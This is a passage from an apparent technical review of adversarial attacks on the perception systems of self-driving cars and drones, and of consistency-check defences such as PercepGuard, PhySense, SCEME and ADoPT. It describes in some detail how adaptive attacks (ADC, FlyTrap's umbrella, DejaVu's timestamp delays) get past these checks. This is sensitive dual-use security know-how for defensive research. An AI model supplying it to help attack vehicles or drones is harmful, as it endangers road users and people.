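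PercepGuard caught every adaptive attack in the road tests, but these attacks used the equivalent of the 20-pixel patch, which had also rarely evaded detection in simulation. Man and colleagues estimate that the 60-pixel version would need a 120-inch screen costing about $40,000. That price may deter casual attackers, but the road tests don't show how PercepGuard would perform against someone who paid for the larger screen.

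The PercepGuard paper also compares its method with SCEME, which checks for contradictions within a single picture. If a picture shows a "person" directly in front of the car, SCEME cannot distinguish a pedestrian crossing while the car waits from a mislabelled vehicle driving ahead. PercepGuard can use movement to separate the two cases. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, it detected 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, a better balance than SCEME achieved on the same videos.

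Giving the recurrent network SCEME's features instead of boxes combines the two methods. Using only the features of each region, the network detected 98% of attacks, and its false positive rate fell to 3%. Adding the gate values, which record how the surroundings changed those features, reduced its accuracy to below 40%. The gates had been useful in SCEME's own tests, so their value seems to depend heavily on the model that uses them.

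Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested PercepGuard's published code against their own attacks on cars, cyclists and pedestrians. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacks, but its false positive rate was 23.3%, more than four times the original figure. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because the attacks made the detector lose them for a few frames. Their boxes then seemed to jump, making them appear to move faster than they did.

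Yu and colleagues were presenting a rival system, so their result calls for some caution. But it also exposes a weakness in the original tests, where the simulated patches always changed a car's label to "person". A track classifier that leans towards "vehicle" does well on that attack because "vehicle" is always the right answer, though it also raises false alarms about real pedestrians.

PercepGuard is also vulnerable to distribution shift. When Man and colleagues trained it on simulated videos and tested it on real ones, the false positive rate was 17%. They advise against training it on American roads and using it unchanged in Britain, where traffic keeps left and the nearest pedestrians therefore appear on the left of the picture instead of the right.

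### Size, texture and the behaviour of others

PhySense, the system that Yu and colleagues developed, uses movement as one clue among several and also tries to supply the correct label. It first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera images, which lets it work with sizes in metres and speeds along the road. It then collects four kinds of evidence:

- **Size.** PhySense compares the object's length, width and height with those of each class in existing datasets.
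- **Texture.** A classifier examines small patches from random places on the object, since metal and clothing have different fine patterns. A sticker covers only part of the surface.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network recognises actions such as turning left from the object's location, speed, acceleration and size. Simple physical rules then remove impossible answers.
- **Interaction.** PhySense looks for pairs of objects that are reacting to each other, such as a car giving way to a cyclist.

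Interactions between road users can expose a false label because other road users respond to the real object. If an attacker makes a car look like a pedestrian to the camera, the driver behind it still keeps a following distance and matches its speed, as they would with any car. To remove this clue, the attacker would also have to influence that driver.

PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a model that labels all the objects in a scene together. In simplified form, it looks for the set of labels y with the highest total

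score = Σₖ [A(yₖ) + B(yₖ)] + Σₖ,ⱼ I(yₖ, yⱼ)

The term A measures how well object k's size and texture suit the label yₖ, and B does the same for its behaviour. The term I measures how well a pair of labels suits the interaction between objects k and j, and the second sum covers only the pairs that interact. The model learns how much weight each class should give to behaviours and interactions. If the best label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and offers the best label as the correction.

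Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two collections of real driving data, nuScenes and KITTI, and on simulated videos from Carla. It detected more than 99.6% of the false labels in every test and corrected at least 98.1% of them. The false positive rate was about 5% on nuScenes and Carla, and zero on KITTI. They also report that both the detector and PhySense chose wrong labels for 5.4% of objects in one nuScenes test. This is hard to reconcile with the 98.3% correction rate in the same test, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

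Most of the remaining errors confused cars with trucks. When Yu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time and retrained the model, the correction rate fell from 98.3% to the following values.

| Evidence removed | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| Size | 70.2% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Interaction | 88.6% |

Size was the strongest clue in PhySense, ahead of motion. An object's real size changes less than its speed, and a patch does not alter it. But PhySense must estimate size from the attacked camera's images, so a patch that distorts the estimate could affect this clue.

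The running time averaged 0.037 seconds per input on a computer with a powerful graphics card, and texture analysis was the longest part. In a simulated drive, the extra delay moved the car less than 3 centimetres from its usual path on average. Yu and colleagues also used the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 to record 8.6 hours of driving, with printed, displayed and projected patterns on other vehicles. They report results close to those on the datasets, but slightly worse when passing objects hid the target.

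Yu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks using a search that proposes many patterns and keeps the most successful ones. Patterns aimed at texture and behaviour got past PhySense on at least one object in 12.0% of cases, and patterns aimed at its final output did so in 7.0%. A third attack, which tried to exploit PhySense's reuse of labels from earlier frames, failed. Targeting the final output should in principle work better than targeting texture and behaviour, because it takes every clue into account. Yu and colleagues think it did worse because each attempt took so long to evaluate, which limited the search, and they expect an attacker with more time to exceed 7.0%.

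### Checking an object's parts

A moving object also has parts that should be present and move together. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses pose-estimation networks to find the head, torso and limbs of a pedestrian, or the wheels, roof and bumpers of a car. An algorithm then matches each set of parts with a tracked object. If the parts of a car lie inside a box labelled "person", the mismatch exposes the false label.

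VOGUES mainly targets tracker attacks, which can do harm without changing a label. One such attack shifts a pedestrian's box to the side of the road while the pedestrian is still in front of the car. The shifted box may move plausibly for a person, so PercepGuard could accept it. VOGUES would find the pedestrian's body parts outside the box and none inside it.

A second recurrent network checks that the parts move consistently over time. Across tests with digital and physical attacks, VOGUES had an average detection rate of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 3.3%. It detected 99.5% of the digital attacks by adversaries who did not know about it, but only about 94% of the physical ones. Muller and colleagues found that an adaptive attack needed to alter the image 30 times as strongly as earlier attacks on trackers, but only about 50% more strongly than a non-adaptive attack in their own tests.

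VOGUES cannot detect false objects that look realistic. A projected picture of a pedestrian has a head and legs in the right places, and if the projection moves realistically, so do its parts. One design goal of FlyTrap, an attack on drones that follow people, was consistency over space and time.

### Comparing the view with the car's own motion

PercepGuard uses the car's speed to judge other objects. The way objects move across the camera picture can also reveal an error in the car's estimate of its own movement. If the navigation system reports that the car has moved three metres forward, nearby buildings should shift across the picture by a predictable amount. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to look for several kinds of sensor attack with one method.

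PhyScout finds distinctive points in the camera images, such as the corners of windows, and follows them through successive frames to work out where they are in three dimensions. It then predicts where each point should appear after the car's reported movement. If zᵢ is a point's observed position in the image and ẑᵢ its predicted position, the average error over n points is

e = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖

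A false GPS signal that suddenly shifts the car's reported position to another street produces a large error, because the camera's view has not changed to match. A signal that shifts the position slowly sideways produces a smaller error. An operator can see which points disagree, so an alarm is easier to understand than one from a neural network.

Geometry alone cannot expose every false label. The corners of a stop sign move across the picture in the same way whether the detector labels it a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Xu and colleagues point to other signs of such attacks, such as textures and colours that contradict the label, and labels that keep changing. Patches often work only from certain distances and angles, so an object's label may change from "truck" to "sky" and back as the car approaches.

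PhyScout was tested in the Carla simulator with Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, and on a physical vehicle. It reportedly took under 100 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor to detect each type of sensor attack tested. PhySense's reported detection times are shorter, but it needs a graphics card that the driving software may already be using.

### False objects in lidar

Attackers can also deceive a lidar by firing laser pulses that add points to its three-dimensional picture, until the detector reports a car that is not there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tests whether the fake car's absence from the previous frames can reveal it, since a real car a few metres ahead would normally have been nearby in those frames.

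The 3D-TC2 method uses up to 20 earlier frames to predict what will occupy each small square of ground in the next frame. It then checks the detector's boxes for that frame against the prediction. If most of the squares inside a box labelled "car" were predicted to contain something else, usually background, 3D-TC2 marks the car as a possible ghost. It processes about 41 frames per second.

You et al. tested 3D-TC2 by adding one ghost object to each of 362 frames from nuScenes, roughly 5 to 8 metres in front of the car. They ran it with two lidar detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. 3D-TC2 detected over 98% of the ghost cars with either detector, but only 57% of the ghost pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. For ghost cyclists, the figures were 95% and 46%.

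You et al. attribute the poor results to the motion model, which classifies small objects badly. This also casts doubt on the 95% for cyclists. In untouched scenes, squares that the model labelled as bicycles filled less than 10% of the area of the cyclists' boxes, so a rule that requires a majority would tend to flag real cyclists as well as ghosts.

Two years later, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) retested 3D-TC2 in *ADoPT* and found that it raised an alarm on about 20% of harmless frames, or about two false alarms per second at ten frames per second. Their own system works directly on the lidar points, without the detector. It estimates how the points in earlier frames have moved, shifts them to where they should be now, and overlays the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters. A cluster that contains only points from the new frame has no history, so it may be a ghost object.

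The table compares the two systems on dense attacks, which add up to 200 points and look like a solid object.

| System | Harmless frames flagged | Ghost cars detected | Ghost cyclists detected | Ghost pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

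ADoPT solves much of the problem with small objects but takes 2.1 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 29 metres in that time, and the ghost appears less than 10 metres away. Cho and colleagues could reduce the delay to 0.7 seconds while keeping about 87% of the accuracy, but that is still slow for a braking decision.

ADoPT's evaluation also used different clustering settings for dense attacks and for sparse ones, which add at most 64 points. With the settings for sparse attacks, ADoPT detected 85.4% of ghost cars and flagged 9.3% of harmless frames. On the road, the type of attack can't be known in advance, so a car would have to use one compromise setting or run both versions and accept more false alarms.

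Both studies added ghosts to single frames. An attacker who keeps the false points in the scene across frames and moves them smoothly gives the ghost a history, and after a few frames the same logic could start to support it. You et al. left such attacks for later work. Cho et al. suggest deleting the false points as soon as the system finds them, so that they never enter the history, but this works only if the system detects the ghost when it first appears.

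### Which evidence can the attacker reach?

Most of these systems check a label using data from the same sensor that was used to produce it, so the check is less independent than it can seem.

| System | Evidence from the attacked sensor | Evidence from another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, basic version | Positions and shapes of the camera's boxes | None |
| PercepGuard with speeds | Positions and shapes of the camera's boxes | Own speed from the speed sensor, relative speed from lidar or radar |
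| PhySense | Size, texture, behaviour and interactions, all from the camera | None in the main version |
| VOGUES | Boxes and parts, found by different networks in the same images | None |
| PhyScout | Camera images or the car's estimated motion, depending on the attack | Whichever of the two the attacker left alone |
| 3D-TC2 and ADoPT | Current and earlier lidar frames | None |

Evidence from the attacked sensor can still help expose a false label. Frames from before the attack are genuine, and a patch on one car does not alter the pixels that show the car behind it. But mud on the lens, or an attacker who can alter the whole image, can corrupt both the label and the evidence used to check it.

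A second sensor is more independent when an attacker needs different equipment and access to deceive it. Man and colleagues note that attacking a speed sensor requires getting within a few centimetres of the car, which is much harder than displaying a pattern in front of it. Radar can also measure an object's motion without using the camera, as one maritime study has tried. However, a second sensor can introduce errors of its own. When Yu and colleagues based PhySense's three-dimensional boxes on lidar, accuracy dropped to 85.6% because the lidar detector sometimes missed objects even without an attack.

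Neither motion nor distance helps with the tampered stop sign. Stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still, and PercepGuard's simulated tests put all traffic signs into a single class. Man and colleagues, much like Yin and colleagues, defend such broad classes by arguing that cars, buses and trucks pose similar dangers, but that argument does not apply to signs. To check a sign's label, a system would need other context, such as a map that records which sign stands at the junction. Man and colleagues mention maps as a possible addition but tested only speeds.

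### Sound over time, and sound with pictures

Speech also has an order that an attack can disturb. Noise that a listener barely notices can make a speech recogniser transcribe a harmless sentence as a command. In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed a check that transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two mostly agree for normal speech but often differ for an attacked recording, for the same reason that attacked images failed the overlapping-patch check of Xiao and colleagues.

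A one-word command leaves little to compare, and a recogniser may transcribe the first half of a harmless sentence differently once it has the rest. As with the patches, varying where the audio is cut makes it harder for an attacker to prepare.

A video of someone speaking provides a second source of evidence. Lips close for sounds such as "p", "b" and "m", so a system can check whether the mouth movements fit the sound at each moment. If an attacker alters only the sound, the lips still match the original sentence. A dubbed film or a badly synchronised video call would also fail this check without any attack, and the check can't be used when a mask covers the speaker's mouth. The protection also depends on how the attack reaches the system. An attacker who plays noise into a room changes only what the microphone records, but one who uploads a finished video can edit both the sound and the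 face.

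## Can an attacker make the context agree with the false label?

An attacker who can alter the evidence behind a consistency check can try to make that evidence agree with the false label. In the stop sign example, the attacker only had to make the context neutral. A real check such as SCEME is harder to satisfy because it computes its score from thousands of numbers. But SCEME is made of neural networks, and its score depends on the pixels of the image, as the detector's labels do. An attacker can therefore search for pixels that produce a harmless score, using much the same methods that find pixels for a false label.

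An ordinary attack on a detector starts from a clean image and makes many small changes, each of which raises the detector's confidence in the false label. Many images would fool the detector, but most of them would also trigger SCEME's alarm. In a made-up example, suppose the alarm sounds when the reconstruction error is above 10. One altered image makes the detector 99% sure that a stop sign is a car, with an error of 14, and another makes it 70% sure, with an error of 8. An attacker using the ordinary method would choose the first image, which SCEME would catch, but one who takes the check into account would choose the second, which would pass.

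An image that fools both the detector and the context check may not exist. If the check relies on evidence the attacker can't change, it may flag every image that fools the detector. The only way to find out is to search for one that the check misses.

### One attack with two goals

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, carried out this search against SCEME. The team included the lead authors of both SCEME and the sentence check, so they were attacking a defence they knew well. In simplified form, their attack looks for the change δ to an image I that minimises

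L_label(I + δ) + α Σᵢ L_context,ᵢ(I + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ τ

The first term is small when the detector gives the labels the attacker wants. The second term adds up the reconstruction errors of all regions in the picture, and is small when every region looks normal for its new label. The weight α balances the two terms, and τ limits the size of the change. In the tests, no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

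SCEME's design makes it harder for an attacker to make the context agree with the false label. Its autoencoders are separate from the detector, and a region's label determines which autoencoder examines it, so the usual method of tracing an error back to the pixels does not work directly. Yin and colleagues solved this problem approximately, in stages, so the separation made the attack less convenient but did not protect SCEME.

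They set the alarm threshold so that 10% of clean pictures would trigger it, then measured two rates. The fooling rate is the share of all attempts that fooled the detector. The pass rate is the share of those successful attempts that also passed the check. Yin and colleagues call this the bypass rate, but this report uses that term for the share of all attempts that achieved both goals, which is the fooling rate multiplied by the pass rate. Each cell in the table below gives the ordinary attack first and the adaptive attack second.

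| Dataset and goal | Fooling rate | Pass rate | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, miscategorising | 97.0% / 88.6% | 19.9% / 90.5% | 19% / 80% |
| PASCAL VOC, hiding | 98.6% / 98.6% | 30.1% / 87.2% | 30% / 86% |
| PASCAL VOC, appearing | 90.5% / 68.2% | 43.6% / 96.4% | 39% / 66% |
| MS COCO, miscategorising | 93.1% / 86.9% | 11.9% / 83.7% | 11% / 73% |
| MS COCO, hiding | 97.3% / 90.8% | 11.2% / 75.5% | 11% / 69% |
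| MS COCO, appearing | 78.1% / 66.4% | 19.4% / 86.1% | 15% / 57% |

For miscategorising attacks on PASCAL VOC, the fooling rate against the detector fell from 97.02% to 88.63%, but the pass rate against the check rose from 19.92% to 90.51%. The attacker's overall success rate therefore rose from about 19% to 80%.

At the threshold used, 90% of clean pictures passed the check. The successful adaptive attacks in the first row passed at almost exactly the same rate, so an alarm was no longer evidence of tampering. The check remained slightly useful on COCO, where it flagged between 14% and 24% of the successful adaptive attacks, compared with 10% of clean pictures.

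The threshold was also too strict for most operators, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce about one false alarm every second. A more lenient threshold would reduce the false alarms but let even more attacks through.

Some of the altered pictures show how the attack worked. In one, Yin and colleagues made the detector label a parked car as a television, and it also detected a table in the car park. In another, it labelled a car as a bicycle and detected a person on top of it. Yin and colleagues did not specify the table or the person. The attack added them because televisions usually appear with tables, and bicycles with riders, so including them lowered the reconstruction errors.

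### How much must the attacker know and control?

These results assume white-box access to both the detector and SCEME. Yin and colleagues also tried a gray-box attack, in which the attacker knows how SCEME works but has neither its learned parameters nor its training pictures. The attacker trains a substitute system on similar pictures, develops an attack against the substitute, and uses that attack on the real system.

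The pass rates hardly changed. For miscategorising attacks on PASCAL VOC, the fooling rate was 88.05% and the pass rate 92.34%, which gives a bypass rate of 81%. The fooling rate fell in some other tests, for example from 98.57% to 85.33% for hiding attacks on PASCAL VOC and from 86.90% to 76.25% for miscategorising attacks on COCO. So secrecy gave the detector some protection but the check almost none. This makes sense, since SCEME learns how ordinary scenes look, and anyone can collect photographs of them.

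The attacker's control over the picture mattered more. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only inside the box around the target object, the fooling rate on PASCAL VOC fell from 88.63% to 66.74% for miscategorising attacks and from 68.20% to 34.54% for appearing attacks. The pass rates stayed close to 90% or above, so the bypass rate for miscategorising attacks was 59% on both PASCAL VOC and COCO.

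That is still about three times the success of the ordinary attack on PASCAL VOC, which is evidence against the idea that an attacker who controls one object can't control its context. In SCEME, the object's own pixels shape much of the evidence, because they affect both the region's features and the gates. However, the noise was digital and could take any value within its limit at every pixel in the box. A printed sticker gives an attacker much less freedom, and the ADC experiments did not use one.

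On COCO, the attack's overall success tended to fall as the number of objects in the picture increased. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker has to keep each additional object consistent with the false label.

Adaptive attacks succeeded far less often against the person re-identification check of Wang and colleagues than against SCEME. They also succeeded far less often against PercepGuard when the patch had to stay on the car. The experiments are too different to compare directly, and each defence was tested by its own designers. But in both of the stronger results, the attacker had to meet a requirement that conflicted with the attack itself, such as giving a car the track of a pedestrian. This conflict was weaker with SCEME because the attacker could adjust the features and their apparent context together.

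### Choosing a plausible false scene

ADC works on SCEME's internal numbers. To fool a check that uses only the list of detected labels, such as the sentence check, the attacker must instead choose a false scene for the detector to report. Co-occurrence statistics, which can help the defender, can just as easily help the attacker choose this scene.

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, used these statistics to attack detectors whose internals they treated as unknown. Their attack also changes or invents other objects in the scene, which they call "helper objects". For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, the attack might also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair that isn't there, because chairs often appear with tables. The attack places invented objects at typical distances and gives them typical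 sizes.

The attacker designs the noise using two known detectors and hopes it will also fool the unknown target. Cai and colleagues tested six such targets on 500 pictures each from PASCAL VOC and COCO. The attacker could query the target two to six times to find out whether the attack had succeeded and whether to add another helper. The table gives the average fooling rate over the six detectors when no pixel value could change by more than 20.

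| What the attack changes | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| The target object only | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| Also helpers with random labels | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Also helpers chosen by co-occurrence | 45.7% | 30.4% |

Helpers made the attack more successful, but most of the gain did not depend on choosing plausible ones. Random helpers produced about 11 of the 17 percentage points gained on PASCAL VOC and about 9 of the 12 on COCO, possibly because adding helpers one at a time gives the attacker several tries. Plausible labels added another 2 to 6 points on average. None of the six detectors had a consistency check, so this extra gain presumably comes from the context that ordinary detectors learn during training.

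A year later, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, added an explicit check for context consistency. Their attacker cannot query the detector and has one attempt, with no feedback. This restriction is realistic because a defender may notice someone who repeatedly submits slightly different versions of the same picture.

The check is a simple rule. Let G(a, b) be the number of times that labels a and b appear together in the training pictures. A list of labels is consistent if

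G(a, b) > η for every pair of labels a and b in the list

With η = 0, the check accepts any pair that has appeared together at least once. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a picture contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. An attack that turns only the crosswalk into a boat fails, because boats and stop signs never appear together in the training data. If the attack also turns the stop sign into water, the list becomes person, boat and water, and the check accepts it.

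Several false scenes may satisfy the rule, and some are easier to produce than others. To choose among these scenes, Cai and colleagues first measured how often an attack could make a detector mistake each kind of object for each other kind. In the next table, an attack counts as successful only if it produced the chosen false label and passed the check. The attacks were tested on 500 pictures from PASCAL VOC and again changed each pixel value by at most 20. The attacker had full access to Faster R-CNN and none to the other three detectors.

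| Detector | Random false scene | Plausible false scene | Plausible scene that is also easy to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.2% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| RetinaNet | 24.4% | 39.6% | 44.0% |
| Libra R-CNN | 30.8% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| FoveaBox | 27.6% | 51.0% | 53.4% |

Planning a plausible scene raised the average success rate against the three unknown detectors from about 28% to 50%. An attacker who could query these detectors and add to the plan after each failure needed three queries to overtake the single blind attempt. When each pixel value could change by at most 10, the blind attack succeeded only 23% to 28% of the time on the unknown detectors, so the check was not the only obstacle.

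The rule is also easy to satisfy. A single training photograph of a boat next to a stop sign would make that pair acceptable, unless the defender raised η. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's co-occurrence data, though they say this is rarely true in practice.

They suggest that defenders keep updating their training data and labels and develop more sophisticated models of context. Updating the data and labels may not help much. The earlier transfer study found an average correlation of 0.90 between the co-occurrence statistics of PASCAL VOC and COCO for the 20 categories they share. If the statistics of two separate photo collections are this similar, an attacker can probably estimate a defender's statistics from public pictures, even after an update.

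Using more kinds of context looks more promising. Both attacks spread digital noise across the whole picture, whereas a person with a few stickers can't make a real crossing look like water. Some physical attacks do, however, place a patch beside an object instead of on it. A false scene may also contradict the previous frame. If a car's camera showed a street a tenth of a second ago, a boat on water is suspicious even if the boat and the water match.

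### An umbrella that passes motion checks

Checks over time are open to the same kind of attack if the attacker can keep the false evidence consistent from frame to frame. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025; published at NDSS 2026) demonstrated this on drones that use a camera to follow a person. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone, which then flies too close.

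The attack exploits the way such drones judge distance. If a person of height s stands at distance d from a camera with focal length f, the person's height in the picture is

p = f s / d

The drone tries to keep p constant by moving forward when the person's box shrinks and backward when it grows. The pattern makes the tracker draw a box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone moves forward until its distance to the person has halved. At close range, someone can catch the drone with a net gun or hit it with the umbrella. The person with the umbrella may be a criminal avoiding the police or someone a stalker is following.

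Xie and colleagues designed one version of the pattern to get past defences that check for consistency. They grouped these defences into three kinds and tested one of each:

- PercepGuard checks whether a box moves like its label, so the attack gives the false box the proportions of a person.
- VOGUES looks for body parts inside the box, so the pattern also makes the pose-estimation network report a human pose, similar to the person's pose just before the umbrella opened.
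- VisionGuard, a defence from 2024, forecasts the vehicle's own motion and raises an alarm if the real motion differs. The attack shrinks the box gradually so that the drone moves smoothly.

The table shows how often the first two defences raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
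| FlyTrap without consistency goals | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap designed to pass the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard failed almost completely against FlyTrap. It had done much better against its designers' own adaptive patches, which had to disguise a car. In a FlyTrap attack, the tracked object is a person, so the label "pedestrian" is correct. The attack falsifies the person's distance, which PercepGuard was not built to check.

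The VOGUES result is less clear. The attack's alarm rate of 52.4% was far above the 3.7% for a person without an umbrella, so the attack did not make the scene look normal. But an ordinary umbrella caused alarms even more often, because it hides the body parts that VOGUES checks. A drone that treated every such alarm as an attack would be unusable in rain, when people carry umbrellas. If the operator made the check tolerant enough for umbrellas, FlyTrap would probably pass too. The 52.4% is also an average across trackers, whose alarm rates ranged from 32.4% to 77.9%.

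VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold that Xie and colleagues tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test was very small, with a single attack sequence of about 130 frames, run in a simulator with movement along a straight line.

Xie and colleagues also had to adapt the defences, which their designers had built for other tasks. They used PercepGuard's published model, but they had to change VOGUES so that it could follow a single object, and they retrained the part that checks movement because the original was not public. The designers of VOGUES might have adapted it better.

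The attack lost little effectiveness when it also had to pass the consistency checks. Xie and colleagues score the attack by how often it shrinks the box by a required amount, averaged over a range of required amounts. Across the four trackers, the average score was 53.6% without consistency goals, 57.3% when the pattern also had to pass PercepGuard, and 48.0% when it had to pass VOGUES. The rise for PercepGuard comes mainly from one tracker and may be partly chance.

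The tests on commercial drones used a version of the umbrella without the consistency goals. In ten flights with each model, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, six times. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir in eight. These results show that the basic attack works on real products, but not that the check-evading pattern would. Xie and colleagues designed that pattern with full knowledge of the tracker, and its effect on an unknown tracker is uncertain. They reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publication.

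They also considered defences that do not rely on consistency. Most methods with mathematical guarantees protect against false labels and would need substantial changes to protect a tracker. One method removes adversarial noise from a tracker's input, but it is too slow for a drone, which can lose its target if it processes frames late. A direct measurement of distance, for example from lidar, would contradict the shrunken box, since a printed pattern doesn't change how far away the umbrella is. But many drones rely on cameras because they are cheap and easy to fit.

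### Genuine data at the wrong time

A second sensor helps only if the system compares readings from the same moment. Cameras and lidars take readings at different rates, so a self-driving car attaches a timestamp to each reading and pairs the ones whose times are close. The timestamp is itself context, because it determines which lidar scan is paired with which picture.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe an attack called DejaVu that changes only this information. Let t_C and t_L be the reported times of a camera picture and a lidar scan, and let u_C and u_L be the times when the sensors really recorded them. The system accepts the pair if

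|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

In one test system, τ was 0.1 seconds. The system can't measure the real difference, |u_C − u_L|. If an attacker makes a scan from half a second ago appear current, the reported difference can be 0.02 seconds, which is below τ, while the real one is 0.5. Every pixel and every lidar point is genuine, so there is no adversarial noise to detect.

Shahriar and colleagues found that delaying lidar data by one frame, about a tenth of a second, was enough to disrupt a detector called MVXNet on KITTI recordings. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects in the right places. The delay lowered the score from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars, from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect, which shows how heavily this detector relied on lidar.

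Many of the boxes behind these drops were probably in slightly outdated positions, so the detector did not necessarily miss nine cars in ten. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and the score counts a box as wrong if it doesn't overlap the real car enough. An outdated position is still a serious error for a vehicle deciding whether it has room to turn.

BEVFusion, a newer detector, was also more sensitive to lidar. Its score for cars on the nuScenes recordings fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a one-frame lidar delay, and to 9.6 when both sensors were one frame late. A defence that compares the two sensors could miss a delay that affects both, because equally old readings can agree with each other and still be wrong about the present.

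A system that tracked cars over time depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%.

Shahriar and colleagues then replayed old lidar scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run, the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a physical car. The attack also requires access to the car's internal network, through a physical port, a software vulnerability or tampering during manufacture. That access is much harder to obtain than a printed umbrella.

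Shahriar and colleagues argue that several existing checks would miss the attack. An old scan still shows objects that move like their labels, so PercepGuard would not flag it. It also still shows an ordinary scene, so SCEME would not flag it either. PhyScout checks for conflicts between sensors, but the researchers expect small timing errors to stay within its tolerance. This reasoning is plausible for delays of a frame or two, though they did not test it on the three systems. A longer delay in a fast-moving car might well produce a conflict that PhyScout could detect.

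Shahriar and colleagues also built a detector that converts camera pictures and lidar scans into a common numerical form and measures how well each of three consecutive pictures matches each of three consecutive scans. A classifier learns the normal pattern of these nine similarities from clean data and flags departures from it. Its AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes when the delay was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when the delays were random. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the detector may not generalise to new driving conditions or adaptive attacks. Since it is another learned check, an attacker could try to choose delays that keep the nine similarities normal.

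Shahriar and colleagues also propose protecting the timestamps directly. Each sensor could cryptographically sign and number its readings, and the car could compare several independent clocks. An attacker can't forge a valid signature by adjusting pixels or delays until a score looks right, so this protection doesn't share the main weakness of ADC's and FlyTrap's targets. But an attacker who takes over the sensor's own computer may be able to sign false times with the genuine key. For such cases, they suggest comparing the readings with the car's measured motion, and slowing down or leaving more space when the sensors seem out of sync.

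## Can context reveal unfamiliar or out-of-place inputs?

Many strange inputs have no attacker behind them. Suppose a car's detector has learned to recognise vehicles, people and road signs from photographs of one warm city. On a long drive it meets three things that those photographs did not show:

- A mattress lies in the road. The detector has no class for mattresses, so this is an unknown object and an out-of-distribution input.
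- A person runs along a motorway. The detector knows people well, but they rarely appear there, so this is an out-of-context object.
- A stop sign stands at a snow-covered junction. Stop signs belong at junctions, and only the snow is new.

The mattress and the runner should trigger an alarm because the car could hit either of them, but the stop sign should not. Snow may make the detector less accurate in general, which is a reason to adjust the detector rather than doubt this sign.

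### Why one score for the whole image confuses them

An anomaly detector usually condenses an image into a single list of numbers and scores how unusual that list is. To see what this mixes up, let c be the setting and y the object in it. The probability of finding the two together is

p(y, c) = p(c) p(y | c)

A whole-image score roughly tracks the left side, so an image can look strange because its setting is rare or because the object is rare in that setting. Suppose one training picture in 10 shows a motorway, and one motorway picture in 10,000 has a runner on it. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a snowy junction, and one junction in 10 has a stop sign, whatever the weather. Both combinations have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the runner and the stop sign get about the same score, even though p(y | c) is 1 in 10,000 for the runner and 1 in 10 for the sign. A whole-image score may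 also miss the mattress if it fills only a small part of the picture.

*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) proves that if a model's summary of an image is the same for a runner on a track and a runner on a motorway, any detector that relies on that summary, however powerful, will make the same decision for both and get one wrong. The proof applies only when the summaries are identical, and a summary of the whole image could in principle preserve the difference. A test of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, is evidence that it often doesn't. CLIP had a ROC-AUC of 0.41 for separating misplaced subjects from ordinary ones in real photographs, which is worse than guessing.

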